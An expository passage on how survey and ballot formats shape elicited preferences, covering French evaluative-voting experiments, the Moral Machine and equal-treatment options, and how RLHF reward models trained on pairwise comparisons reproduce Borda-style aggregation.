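Some of the difference comes from how blanks were counted. Under the ballot instructions, a blank counted as 0, which is the lowest grade on (0,1,2) but the middle grade on (−1,0,1). If someone gives the top grade to three candidates and leaves the other seven blank, the ballot's mean is 0.6 on the first scale and, after the shift, 1.3 on the second, although the person's opinions are the same. The researchers couldn't subtract this effect because people rarely marked the box for 0, so a blank could be either a deliberate zero or a skipped line.

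Blank lines could not count as top grades, so the researchers compared the shares of top grades on the two scales. Joly's share was 8 percent on (0,1,2) and 20 percent on (−1,0,1), and Mélenchon's was 24 and 34 percent. The researchers also looked at approved candidates, whom respondents had presumably thought about. On (−1,0,1), 73 percent of respondents gave the top grade to everyone they approved. On (0,1,2), 53 percent gave at least one approved candidate the middle grade and gave no approved candidate a lower one. People seem to have given the top grade on (−1,0,1) to anyone they supported at all because it was the only positive number available.

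The evidence for reluctance to give a negative grade is weaker. Hollande's share of lowest grades fell from 42 percent on (0,1,2) to 26 percent on (−1,0,1), and Bayrou's from 35 to 17 percent. Baujard and colleagues argue that few people can have had no opinion of such prominent politicians, so many must have been reluctant to give −1. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues had found a similar reluctance in 1991, when they asked people to rate their own success in life. But giving the lowest grade also took more effort on (−1,0,1), where respondents had to mark −1, than on (0,1,2), where they could leave the grade blank. The ballots therefore don't distinguish reluctance to give a negative grade from unwillingness to make the effort.

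### Random assignment in 2017

Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2020), in *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*, dealt with this problem at the next election. They counted a blank as the lowest grade on every scale and told respondents so. On scales with negative grades, respondents could therefore give −1 by leaving a blank but had to mark a 0. They also handed out the scales at random within each polling station, whereas the 2012 team had used one scale per town. In Strasbourg, 1,016 people took part, each with one of four scales: (0,1,2), (−1,0,1), (0,1,2,3) or (−1,0,1,2).

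Six politicians stood in both 2012 and 2017. The table gives their mean grades on the three-grade scales, with 1 added to scores on the (−1,0,1) scale.

| Candidate | 2012, (0,1,2) | 2012, (−1,0,1) | 2017, (0,1,2) | 2017, (−1,0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le Pen | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Mélenchon | 0.78 | 1.06 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| Philippe Poutou | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Nicolas Dupont-Aignan | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
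| Nathalie Arthaud | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Cheminade | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.37 |

The last four are minor candidates. The negative scale raised their scores by an average of 0.37 in 2012, when a blank counted as the middle grade, and by 0.20 in 2017, when it counted as the lowest. The comparison is rough, because the 2012 figures come from weighted ballots in two towns and the 2017 figures from unweighted ballots in one. But about half of the 2012 effect remained once blanks could no longer produce it, so the minus sign changes the grades people write.

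The four-grade scales gave a similar result. All the minor candidates except Dupont-Aignan gained significantly from the negative grade, as did Mélenchon and the Socialist Benoît Hamon. Neither Le Pen nor the conservative François Fillon gained significantly at the 5 percent level on scales of either length.

The difference comes from how people grade candidates they don't approve. Those who didn't approve Le Pen or Fillon almost always gave them the lowest grade, whatever number it had. Those who didn't approve Cheminade were less likely to give him the lowest grade when it was −1 than when it was 0. Baujard and colleagues think people were unwilling to punish a candidate they knew little about, and felt safe being generous because he had no chance of winning.

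The 2017 results also led the researchers to revise their two types of candidate. They had defined the divisive type by strong feelings on both sides, but people who approved Le Pen or Fillon were no more likely to give them the top grade than supporters of other major candidates were to give it to theirs. The researchers now call a major candidate "polarizing" if people who don't approve the candidate reject them sharply.

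Many people rejected Le Pen by leaving her line blank, as the instructions allowed. If the researchers had counted blanks as the middle grade, her score would have been much higher on the same ballots.

### Longer scales and unequal influence

The number of grades on a scale affected how voters graded candidates less than the presence of a negative grade did. Baujard and colleagues sorted the 0 to 20 grades from 2012 into three equal bands and compared them with the grades on the (0,1,2) scale. The lowest band held 59.7 percent of the grades, against 60.7 percent for the lowest grade on the shorter scale, and the top share was 17 percent on both. The distributions differed at the 5 percent level only for Sarkozy and Joly, and neither difference was significant at the 1 percent level.

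People also made little use of the extra grades. About two-thirds of the grades in Strasbourg were 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20, and the researchers suggested that nine grades would suit most voters better than 21. The long ballot also produced more blank or invalid rating ballots, 6.5 percent in Strasbourg compared with 1.2 percent in Louvigny. Strasbourg's respondents even spoiled the approval half of the sheet more often, although it was identical everywhere.

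In 2017 the 661 participants in Hérouville-Saint-Clair, a town in Normandy, rated candidates either from 0 to 3 or from 0 to 5. After the researchers divided each score by the top grade, the major candidates had much the same scores on both scales. Two little-known candidates did slightly better on the 0-to-5 scale, where François Asselineau scored 0.09 rather than 0.06 and Cheminade 0.08 rather than 0.06. Differences this small would be harmless in an election but could matter in a close contest among obscure options.

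Baujard and colleagues worried more about how much of the scale people used. On the 0 to 3 ballots, 83.5 percent of respondents used the full range, compared with only 65 percent on the 0 to 5 ballots. Nearly everyone gave somebody a 0, so those who didn't use the full range were people who thought no candidate deserved the top grade. Only 4.5 percent of the 0 to 5 ballots contained nothing but 0s and 5s. A respondent who gives one candidate 5 and another 0 moves them five points apart in the total, while one who stops at 3 moves them only three. The researchers call this regrettable because otherwise equal voters end up with unequal influence.

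Sylvain Spinelli, president of a French association that promotes this kind of voting, is less troubled by mild grades, which he describes as a way of "abstaining just a bit" that people should be free to use. His argument is good if voters whose top grade is 3 care less about the outcome, since ratings are meant to let intensity count, but weaker if they are grading politicians as a strict teacher marks essays. Spinelli himself accepts that some voters may confuse the two.

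Normalization would restore equal influence. Under relative utilitarianism, a rule that the economists Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens developed, each person's worst option counts as 0 and their best as 1, with the others in proportion:

normalized rating = (rating − lowest rating) / (highest rating − lowest rating)

Ratings of 3, 1 and 0 become 1, 1/3 and 0, but so do ratings of 0.3, 0.1 and 0, so any real difference in intensity is lost.

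### Who fills in a second ballot

About half of the people who cast an official ballot declined the experimental one, and those who accepted it voted differently from the electorate as a whole. In 2012, 41 percent of the participants who named their official choice had voted for Hollande, compared with 33 percent of all voters at the same polling stations and 29 percent nationally. For Le Pen, the figures were 6, 13 and 18 percent.

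To correct for the difference between participants' official votes and the national result, Baujard and colleagues kept only the 1,294 ballots on which voters had stated their official vote. They weighted each ballot by the national share of the candidate that voter had chosen, divided by the candidate's share among participants. A Le Pen voter got a weight of 3.05 and a Joly voter 0.39, so one Le Pen voter counted as much as nearly eight Joly voters. Around 76 Le Pen voters represented 18 percent of the electorate. The weighting changed the results considerably, moving Sarkozy from fifth to second in approvals.

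Weighting corrects the proportions of each candidate's voters, but it is reliable only if Le Pen voters who took part think like those who didn't, which is doubtful. A person who volunteers to judge ten politicians twice may well see some good in several of them, and if so the weighted results make Le Pen's electorate look more open to other candidates than it was. For 2017 the researchers left weights out of the main analysis, partly because weighting can magnify the habits of a few people, and relied on random assignment instead. Their 2017 findings are thus better evidence about how a scale changes people's answers than about whom France would have elected. Candidates would also campaign differently under another voting rule, as the 2014 article points out, and an experimental ballot can't measure that.

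### The 2022 survey and majority judgment

In 2022 the researchers added an online survey, which did not depend on who was willing to stay at a polling station. *Dataset Description*, by Lebon, Baujard and colleagues, reports that it covered 1,972 people, representative of the French population, in the ten days before the first round. All respondents used approval voting. Then 1,002 of them rated the candidates from −1 to 4, and the other 970 used majority judgment, with six verbal grades from "to reject" to "excellent". A blank always counted as the lowest grade.

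*2022 French Presidential Election* (Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon, 2025) reports that the same candidate would have won under the official rule and all three alternatives. Two of the alternatives also ranked the candidates in an order fairly close to the official one. These results differed from those of the earlier French experiments, and the researchers attribute the difference to a change in how voters saw the candidates. The new kind of sample may also have contributed, because ballots from polling stations still gave very different orders that year. *Voter Autrement 2022, Protocole In Situ Strasbourg* (Igersheim, 2022) reports that Le Pen came third in the official vote at two Strasbourg stations, but among the experiment's participants she came ninth by approval, tenth by ratings and eleventh by majority judgment. Those are raw figures from a district where Mélenchon took 42 percent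 of the vote, nearly twice his national share, and he came first there in every format.

The 2025 article also warns that results under majority judgment can change abruptly. In France, the method has already been used in some participatory budgets and in the Primaire populaire, a vote meant to unite the left behind one presidential candidate (Renard, 2023, *Faut-il se méfier du jugement majoritaire ? (I)*).

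The tie-break is one source of abrupt changes. There are only a few grades, so many candidates share a median. In Igersheim's Strasbourg data, six of the twelve candidates had a median of "insufficient" and four had "to reject". Majority judgment breaks these ties by comparing how many people graded a candidate above the median with how many graded the candidate below it. Candidates with more grades above the median come first, ordered by how many of those grades they have. Candidates with more grades below it come last, and the more of those they have, the lower they rank. Suppose 100 people grade three candidates who share a median.

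| Candidate | Above the median grade | At the median grade | Below the median grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40 | 21 | 39 |
| Y | 30 | 45 | 25 |
| Z | 20 | 45 | 35 |

X comes first, Y second and Z third. If two of the 40 people who graded X above the median lower their grade to the median, X has 38 people above and 39 below. The larger group is now the one below, and because 39 is more than Z's 35, X drops from first place to last. If the grades were averaged instead, the same two changes would barely alter X's score.

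A median can also fail to reflect a large difference in support. In Strasbourg, 23 percent of respondents graded President Emmanuel Macron "good" or "very good", compared with 12 percent for the Socialist Anne Hidalgo. Macron was also well ahead of her in approvals and points. But majority judgment ranked Hidalgo third and Macron fourth, because 49.8 percent of the 421 ballots graded her above "insufficient" and 49.1 percent graded him above it, a difference of about three people.

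In *Pourquoi le jugement majoritaire*, Laraki (2022) defends majority judgment, which he helped invent, by observing that every voting rule has paradoxes, so none can be judged by examples. He is right that a single awkward case doesn't refute a rule, but the size of the jumps still matters to anyone who polls a few hundred people, because a slightly different sample could easily contain two or three different answers.

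The Strasbourg participants had no clear favorite among the formats. Of those who tried approval and ratings, 26 percent preferred approval, 25.5 percent preferred ratings, 26 percent liked both, and 14 percent preferred the official ballot. Those who tried approval and majority judgment answered similarly. All the participants had volunteered to test new ballots, so people in general may be less keen on them.

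### Rules for an AI model in place of candidates

French voters had years to form an opinion of Le Pen, but people asked by a developer whether a chatbot should volunteer safety warnings may never have considered the question. Many proposed rules for AI are therefore more like the little-known Cheminade than Le Pen, and the scores of little-known candidates depended most on the scale. On a scale with a neutral zero in the middle, such as the one Hitzig and colleagues used for their rubrics, a criterion that everyone leaves at 0 scores higher than one that 45 percent of people rate at 10 and 55 percent at −10. A developer might be content with that result, but it would be a mistake to take it as support for the first criterion.

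An election fills one post, so only the order of the candidates matters. An AI developer can adopt any number of rules. If it adopts every rule that scores above the middle of the scale, for example, the level of the scores matters too. In 2012, no candidate scored above the middle of the (0,1,2) scale, which was 1; Hollande led with 0.94. On the (−1,0,1) scale, Hollande, Bayrou and Mélenchon all scored above the middle, which was 0.

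Survey designers need to decide how to treat blanks before anyone answers, and to record the blanks afterward. The 2022 dataset leaves ungraded candidates as empty cells, so an analyst can count them as the lowest grade, as the middle grade or not at all, and see whether the result changes. The same survey asked for people's sincere opinion of each candidate on a scale from 0 to 20, where a blank meant no opinion. Respondents will often have no opinion about unfamiliar rules, and if they could tick a box to say so, the analyst wouldn't have to guess.

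A proposed rule, unlike a candidate in an election, can also be rewritten. If a third of respondents give it the lowest grade, a developer can find out what they object to, revise the rule and ask again. The spread of grades is more useful for this than the total, and approvals alone would not show whether the people who withheld them were hostile or indifferent.

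## The Moral Machine with and without an equal-treatment option

The Moral Machine, an online game about accidents involving self-driving cars, asked players which of two groups the car should kill. They had to pick one, whereas a French voter who thought equally well of two candidates could give them the same grade. When two psychologists later asked similar questions and added the answer "treat equally", most people chose it. The game's creators and their critics still disagree about which format better reflects what people want from a machine.

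### Forty million choices between two accidents

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 39.61 million decisions by more than two million people in 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, a self-driving car that can't stop in time can either stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The respondent clicks on the outcome they prefer. Each group has one to five characters from a cast of 20.

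Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other 12 contrasted the two groups on gender, age, fitness, social status, species (humans or pets) or number, with two dilemmas for each. Every dilemma also varied three features at random: which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

The researchers used conjoint analysis, which estimates how much each feature matters from people's choices between options that differ in several features at once. Respondents never say how much age matters to them, but an analyst can estimate it by comparing how often they spare the young with how often they spare the old. The computer varies the features at random, so the influence of the other features averages out. The difference between the two rates is the average marginal component effect, or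 AMCE. For age it was 0.49, which means respondents spared the young about three times in four, since age dilemmas set the young against the old.

Respondents most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also tended to spare people who were crossing legally and people of high status. They weakly preferred to spare women, fit people and pedestrians, and to have the car stay on course.

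An AMCE depends on both how many people favor a feature and how much weight they give it. Suppose 100 people face three equally common dilemmas.

| Dilemma | 60 people save | 40 people save |
|---|---|---|
| Young person crossing legally, old person jaywalking | Young | Old |
| Young person jaywalking, old person crossing legally | Old | Old |
| Both crossing legally | Young | Old |

Suppose 60 of 100 respondents care most about the law and use age only to break ties, while the other 40 always save the old. Overall, respondents save the young 40 percent of the time and the old 60 percent, so the average marginal component effect (AMCE) for youth is −0.20. Yet the first 60 would save the young person if nothing else differed. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) showed in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that an AMCE can point the opposite way from the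 majority's preference. In the simplest designs, the AMCE is proportional to a difference in Borda scores. Each click only ranks two outcomes, but many clicks together give some information about how strongly respondents care about one feature relative to the others in the game.

In 2017 a German ethics commission said that self-driving cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues noted that this clashed with the players' strong preference for sparing the young. They warned of a strong backlash if a car sacrificed children, but they didn't argue that policymakers must follow public opinion, and they acknowledged that the players were a self-selected group.

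### Adding the answer "treat equally"

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the game could hardly detect support for a rule like the German one because it gave people no way to express that support. In April 2019 they recruited about 3,000 people in samples built to resemble the American and British populations. After excluding 647 who failed attention checks, they had 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons.

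The study's questions were simpler than the Moral Machine's. Each of the eight asked for a policy on a single feature, such as whether cars should kill elderly people to save children or the reverse. Respondents were randomly assigned to one of two versions: 1,129 could choose only between those two answers, and 1,223 could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

The answers of people who had to choose whom to save closely matched the Moral Machine's worldwide results, with 87.7 percent choosing to save women over men. When people could choose equal treatment, 97.9 percent did so on the question about gender and 77.3 percent on the question about age, according to Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more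 people or fewer.

At least 85 percent of people would apparently save women if they had to choose, but would rather have a car that treats men and women equally. Random assignment should have made the two groups alike, and only 2.1 percent turned down equal treatment when they could have it. If people had been indifferent between saving men and saving women, those who had to choose would have split about evenly.

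In a second study, Bigman and Gray checked whether people liked the new answer only because it didn't mention killing. They rewrote the answer to say that cars should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question, then surveyed 843 Americans from an online panel. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6 percent), fitness (88.8 percent) and social status (84.7 percent). Lawfulness was the main exception, with 53.1 percent preferring to spare the law-abiding.

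A third study asked 993 Americans which of two cars they would allow on the road. The first car's decisions depended only on the situation, such as how many people were at risk. The second car's decisions also depended on personal features such as age, gender and status. The first car got 89.9 percent of the votes. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the question was itself a forced choice, with no option for someone who wanted cars to spare children but ignore gender and status.

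### The game's creators respond

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that the new answer, "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally", left out the word "kill", which appeared in the other two answers. It could have said just as accurately that the car "should indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much worse. They also pointed out that the second study's rewording cut the share of equality answers by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

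The wording clearly could matter, but it may not explain the whole drop, because the second study also used a different panel and had no British respondents. The drop also varied by feature, with support for ignoring gender falling by only about five points.

Awad and colleagues also argued that players could have expressed a belief in equality by ignoring a feature. Someone who thinks age shouldn't count could decide every dilemma on other grounds, for instance by always letting the car go straight. If millions of people had done this, they wrote, the analysis would have found no preference about age.

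That is true only if nearly everyone did it. If 49 percent of players always saved the young and the other 51 percent ignored age completely, the AMCE would be 0.49, the reported value. It would also be 0.49 if every player leaned moderately toward the young. So we can't tell from the average whether the public is split over whether age should count or agrees that it should count somewhat. Individual records would not help much, since each session had only two dilemmas that focused on age.

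### What 585,531 people did with the sliders

The creators had unpublished data on this question. After 13 dilemmas, players could agree to help the researchers understand their decisions. Those who agreed saw nine sliders, one for each feature. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and a player who wanted equal treatment could put it in the middle. Awad and colleagues reported the final positions for 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, more than 99 percent of those who saw the page.

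For species, number, age and lawfulness, where players had shown strong preferences in the game, most people set the slider toward one side, and the middle was not the most common position. The middle was the most common position for gender, fitness, staying on course and sparing pedestrians, where players had shown weak preferences. The slider and the dilemmas clearly differed only on social status. Players tended to save people of high status in the dilemmas but most often asked for equal treatment on the slider. Awad and colleagues suggested that the choices in the dilemmas revealed an implicit bias that players would be unhappy to see a car act on.

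Each slider started at a rough estimate of the player's preference, based on the choices they had just made, rather than at the midpoint. A player who left a slider alone therefore automatically agreed with their earlier choices. For at least one of the nine features, only 190,862 people moved the slider, and about two-thirds left it where it was. The researchers repeated the analysis with only the sliders that people had moved and found the same pattern. This is a better test, but it doesn't remove the problem, because people who adjust a suggested number often stop too close to it. Starting half of the players at the midpoint would have shown how much the starting position mattered.

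The slider results also support Bigman and Gray more than the reply suggests. Awad and colleagues counted gender and fitness as cases where the sliders confirmed the game's results, because the game had shown only weak preferences. But the most common slider position for both was equal treatment, which is also what Bigman and Gray's respondents chose. On lawfulness, the slider results match the view of the small majority in the second study who would spare the law-abiding. The main conflict is over age, where most of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose equality and the slider users did not.

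### How much a feature weighs and whether it may count

The game measures how people weigh features when they conflict. If a car can save either one child or two elderly people, the AMCEs for age and number give some idea of which outcome people would prefer. Bigman and Gray's equality answer measures whether people think the car may consider a feature at all. Players used the sliders to show how important a feature should be, which is closer to a rating. The sliders' middle position had no label, so it could mean that the feature must not count or that the player had no view.

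A person's firm view on one of these questions may not follow from their answer to the other. Bigman and Gray point out that if the game had made people choose between Black and white pedestrians, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but this wouldn't show that people want cars to discriminate by race. Many anti-discrimination laws similarly forbid employers to consider certain facts about an applicant, even if the employer or the public has a strong preference.

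The equality answer is therefore more useful to a developer for deciding which considerations to rule out, and forced choices are more useful for weighing the rest. Asking only for forced choices skips the first decision. If people are asked only about single features, they can endorse equal treatment for each one without facing the tradeoffs.

An equality answer can also have several meanings. In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. On 15 such questions, 60 people had to choose a patient, while 62 others could also answer "flip a coin". The second group chose the coin flip 30 percent of the time.

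If the people who chose the coin flip had no preference, an analyst could predict the forced-choice result by splitting their votes evenly between the patients. Another common shortcut is to leave those votes out.

| Method | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Coin-flip votes split evenly | 77% |
| Coin-flip votes left out | 89% |
| Respondents who had to choose | 83% |

Neither shortcut matches what people chose when they had to, and both differences were statistically significant. The forced-choice result is what we would expect if about 71 percent of the coin-flip votes had gone to the more popular patient. Many people who would rather flip a coin therefore seem to favor one patient, though less heavily than those who choose outright.

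McElfresh and colleagues list several possible reasons for wanting to flip a coin. The patients may seem too similar, both may seem deserving, neither may seem deserving, or each may be better in some respects. Some people also don't want to "play god". With a single button for "equal" or "tie", which chatbot comparisons sometimes include, all of these reasons produce the same answer. Follow-up answers such as "too similar to call" and "this should not be my decision" would distinguish them.

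### What a car should do if it treats people equally

Paulo and colleagues argue that people who choose "equal treatment" are asking for impartiality, meaning that certain facts about the victims, such as age, must not influence the decision. Impartiality rules out some ways of deciding, but the car must still hit someone, so it also needs a decision rule. The car could choose at random, alternate between the two kinds of victim, or stay on course.

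These rules treat the victims differently. If a woman is standing in the car's path and a man is standing to the side, a random choice gives each the same chance of dying. Staying on course always kills the woman, though not because of her gender. Earlier studies had concentrated on randomness. De Freitas and Cikara (2021) found that cars that killed at random caused less moral outrage than cars that deliberately killed members of a particular group. Paulo and colleagues, who cite this work, suspect that people liked the random choice for its impartiality rather than its randomness.

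A November 2023 survey tested this by giving 102 people nine dilemmas. Respondents chose between killing a man or a woman, a doctor or a homeless person, and a child or an elderly person. Each pair appeared three times, each time with a different impartial rule as the third option. The rules stated the deaths they would cause, which largely answers the objection about the missing word "kill". Respondents chose staying on course 76.1 percent of the time when it was offered, compared with 67.0 percent for a random choice and 61.1 percent for alternating.

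Together with the earlier studies, this gives three wordings of the impartial answer.

| Impartial answer | Chosen for gender | Chosen for age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the lives of both groups equally | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering the feature | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Follow a stated rule (average of three rules) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

The studies used different samples, and the last was small, so the exact differences between them are unreliable. But the results for gender and age clearly differ. About nine people in ten or more want cars to ignore gender, however researchers word the answer. On age, the majority for equal treatment shrinks as the answer becomes more explicit, and in the last study 58.8 percent of answers favored saving the child. The original game's results probably reflect a real preference among many people for sparing children, but misrepresent what people want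 cars to do about gender.

### The same dispute over AI models

Researchers now also put forced choices to AI models. Mazeika and colleagues used them to argue that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked the same model to compare lives in every pair of 11 countries. It favored some countries over others on a four-point scale without a midpoint, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale.

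Khan and colleagues concluded that the format had largely created the preferences, but the human results suggest some caution. Nearly everyone preferred to treat men and women equally when that option was available, yet people who had to choose leaned heavily toward women, and that leaning was not an artifact of the format. GPT-4o's forced answers could likewise reflect a real bias that a neutral option hides. The model may behave differently in a task where it has to rank people than it does when it can decline to choose.

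*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) removed its "balanced" option after a pilot in which every model chose it over a selfish and a generous option every time, leaving no differences to study. But models don't always prefer a neutral answer. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) let them flip a coin to decide between two patients, and they did so much less often than people did.

Researchers also judge models against the Moral Machine's human results. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured alignment as the distance between a model's AMCEs for the nine features and those of the game's players. A model that ignores gender has an AMCE of zero for gender. It therefore counts as less aligned on that feature than a model that favors women as much as the players did, although 97.9 percent of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose equal treatment.

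In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) adapted the dilemmas to robots that must decide whom to help first, again with no equal option. There is a case for forced choice here because a robot that can help only one person at a time has to start with someone, though it could also use an impartial rule of the kind Paulo and colleagues describe, such as starting with whoever asked first. The human scores in this audit run from 0 for the country with the weakest preference to 1 for the country with the strongest, so no score means equal treatment. Japan, for example, scores 0 for helping the larger group, although Japanese players did on balance favor saving more people.

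*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) used the game's data to simulate approvals, with 137 voters and 100 candidate policies in each simulated election. In one version, both voters and policies decide random dilemmas using their weights for the features. These simulated voters almost never have a tie between the two options. Approvals derived from such weights can show how well a policy matches a voter's choices, but not whether the voter would reject every policy that takes gender into account.

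## Pairwise comparisons in standard preference training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train a chatbot on human judgments, also uses forced choice. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes RLHF as the foundational technique of current AI alignment, used at all the leading labs. The method assumes that each answer has one true score and that disagreement between respondents is noise. When respondents' preferences really do differ, training combines their choices much as a Borda count combines ranked votes.

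### From choices to a trained model

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and respondents compare the answers two at a time.

Engineers then fit a reward model to the choices, using the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

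If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 percent. A lead of 1 makes it 73 percent, and a lead of 2 makes it 88 percent. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change the probabilities.

The reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. Engineers adjust it to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. For each comparison they compute

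loss = −log(predicted probability of the choice the respondent made)

and they minimize the total. If the model gave the chosen answer a 90 percent chance, the loss is 0.11. If it gave that answer a 10 percent chance, the loss is 2.30. Once fitted, the network can also score answers that nobody has compared.

In the last stage, engineers train the chatbot to maximize

average score − λ × (drift from the starting model)

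The drift term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the chatbot's probabilities for different answers have moved from those of the starting model. The number λ sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the starting model has already learned about fluent language and reasonable responses, and the engineers don't want to lose that learning. According to *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026), the penalty also guards against over-optimization, in which the chatbot learns to give answers that score well but aren't good.

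The ideal result of this stage has a simple form. The trained chatbot gives each answer a probability proportional to

(probability under the starting model) × e^(score / λ)

With a small λ, even a slight lead in score becomes a large lead in probability.

### Why developers ask for comparisons

Many qualities that developers want from a chatbot have no correct value to check against. *Lecture 8* of the RLHF Book gives as examples which poem is better, which explanation is clearer and which tone is kinder. Someone who doesn't know whether a poem deserves a 6 or a 7 can often say which of two poems they prefer. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) consider numerical reports of value too much to ask of most respondents.

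The best argument for comparisons is probably that they don't involve a scale. Some people grade harshly, some rate everything highly and some avoid negative numbers. These habits distort ratings, as the value surveys and the French ballots showed, but they don't affect a choice between two answers. Each choice also counts equally, so nobody gains influence by using the ends of a scale.

But each comparison contains very little information. It has only two possible results and concerns a single prompt, so it can't show whether the respondent cares more about that prompt than about another. Choosing pairs at random also wastes comparisons on pairs with an obvious winner. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated 100 items with known true values and tried several ways of pairing them. A tournament that kept matching items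 with uncertain results needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. The Bradley-Terry model with random pairs did better only with more than 17,500. Every item in these simulations had one true value for everybody, so the results show how to reduce noise but don't address disagreement.

### Why the scores follow Borda's rule

If a developer has unlimited comparisons, draws the two answers in each pair independently, and can give every answer whatever score fits best, the fitted scores rank the answers in the same order as their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues trace the main step of the proof to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

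Raising one answer's score slightly changes the total loss at a rate proportional to the answer's predicted average win rate minus its actual average win rate, which is its Borda score. If the prediction is too low, raising the score reduces the loss, and if it is too high, lowering the score does. At the best fit, neither change can reduce the loss, so the predicted and actual average win rates must be equal for every answer.

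Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the higher-scoring of two answers is more likely to beat any given opponent, so it also has the higher predicted average against the same set of opponents. The order of the scores therefore matches the order of the Borda scores.

In the example of 100 people and three answers about basic income, A was the balanced summary, B added a tentative conclusion and C gave a firm verdict. The answers' average win rates were 0.51, 0.645 and 0.345. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these people's choices gives A a score of 0, B 0.38 and C −0.46.

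| Pair | Actual share | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 51% | 41% |
| A over C | 51% | 61% |
| B over C | 80% | 70% |

No three scores could reproduce the actual shares. A narrowly beats B, so A would need a higher score than B. But then A would also have to beat C by more than B does, and it doesn't. The best fit gets all three averages right but is off by ten percentage points on every pair. For example, it predicts that 59 percent of people would choose B over A, although 51 percent prefer A.

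Suppose the starting model gives each answer a third of the time. With λ at 1, the trained chatbot gives B 47 percent of the time. With λ at 0.1, it gives B 98 percent of the time, although only 29 people in 100 like B best.

Many developers collect several judgments of each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the rule from Borda's to Copeland's. If the majority label reflects all 100 people, A comes first because it beats both B and C, and B's 80 to 20 win over C now counts no more than either of A's 51 to 49 wins.

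Small panels don't have this effect. If three people drawn at random label each pair, 51.5 percent of panels favor A over B, hardly more than before, while the share favoring B over C rises to 90 percent, so B stays first. In a large population with these proportions, a panel would need roughly 460 members before A overtook B. Engineers who take majority votes to reduce noise may therefore end up with a rule somewhere between Borda's and Copeland's, depending on panel size.

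Real reward models also can't score each answer independently, because one network scores them all. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that when the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, the fitted model can rank one answer below another even though every respondent prefers it. One set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, and the model can get a unanimous pair wrong if that improves the fit to the others. A later proof extends the result to richer kinds of reward model. The Borda theorem is therefore best read as describing what the training is meant to achieve.

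### Near-duplicate answers

An answer's Borda score depends on which other answers it is compared with. Suppose the developer shows people only A and B, and 51 percent prefer A. The developer then adds a clumsier paraphrase of B. Everyone likes the paraphrase slightly less than B, but the same 49 percent still prefer it to A. A's average win rate remains 0.51, while B's rises from 0.49 to 0.745, because half of B's comparisons are now with the paraphrase and B wins all of those.

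Duplicate answers can change the result even if people see no difference between them. In the three-answer example, suppose the starting model writes 29 versions of A for every B and every C, and respondents split evenly when comparing two versions of A. Most of B's comparisons are now against A, so its big win over C counts for less, and A narrowly overtakes B. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so the winner may depend on how often the starting model wrote each answer.

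Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang proposed giving less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. Their method places the answers in a mathematical space where similar answers lie close together, and weights each one by the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other answer. Adding a near-duplicate barely changes the scores if small differences between answers make only small differences to people's preferences. Someone still has to decide which answers count as similar. For example, two medical answers may differ only by the word "not", and a respondent is unlikely to consider them duplicates.

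### What a win rate says about welfare

Until now the 100 people have always chosen the answer they prefer. Real respondents are less consistent, and their inconsistency can be informative if they waver more when they care less. Suppose each person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model of their own:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−β(value of A − value of B))

Here the values run from 0 to 1, and β measures how consistently people choose. At a β of 4.6, a person picks a worthless answer over a perfect one 1 percent of the time. The values in the next table are the 100 people's ratings divided by ten.

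| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate if people never err | 0.51 | 0.645 | 0.345 |
| Average win rate with β at 4.6 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
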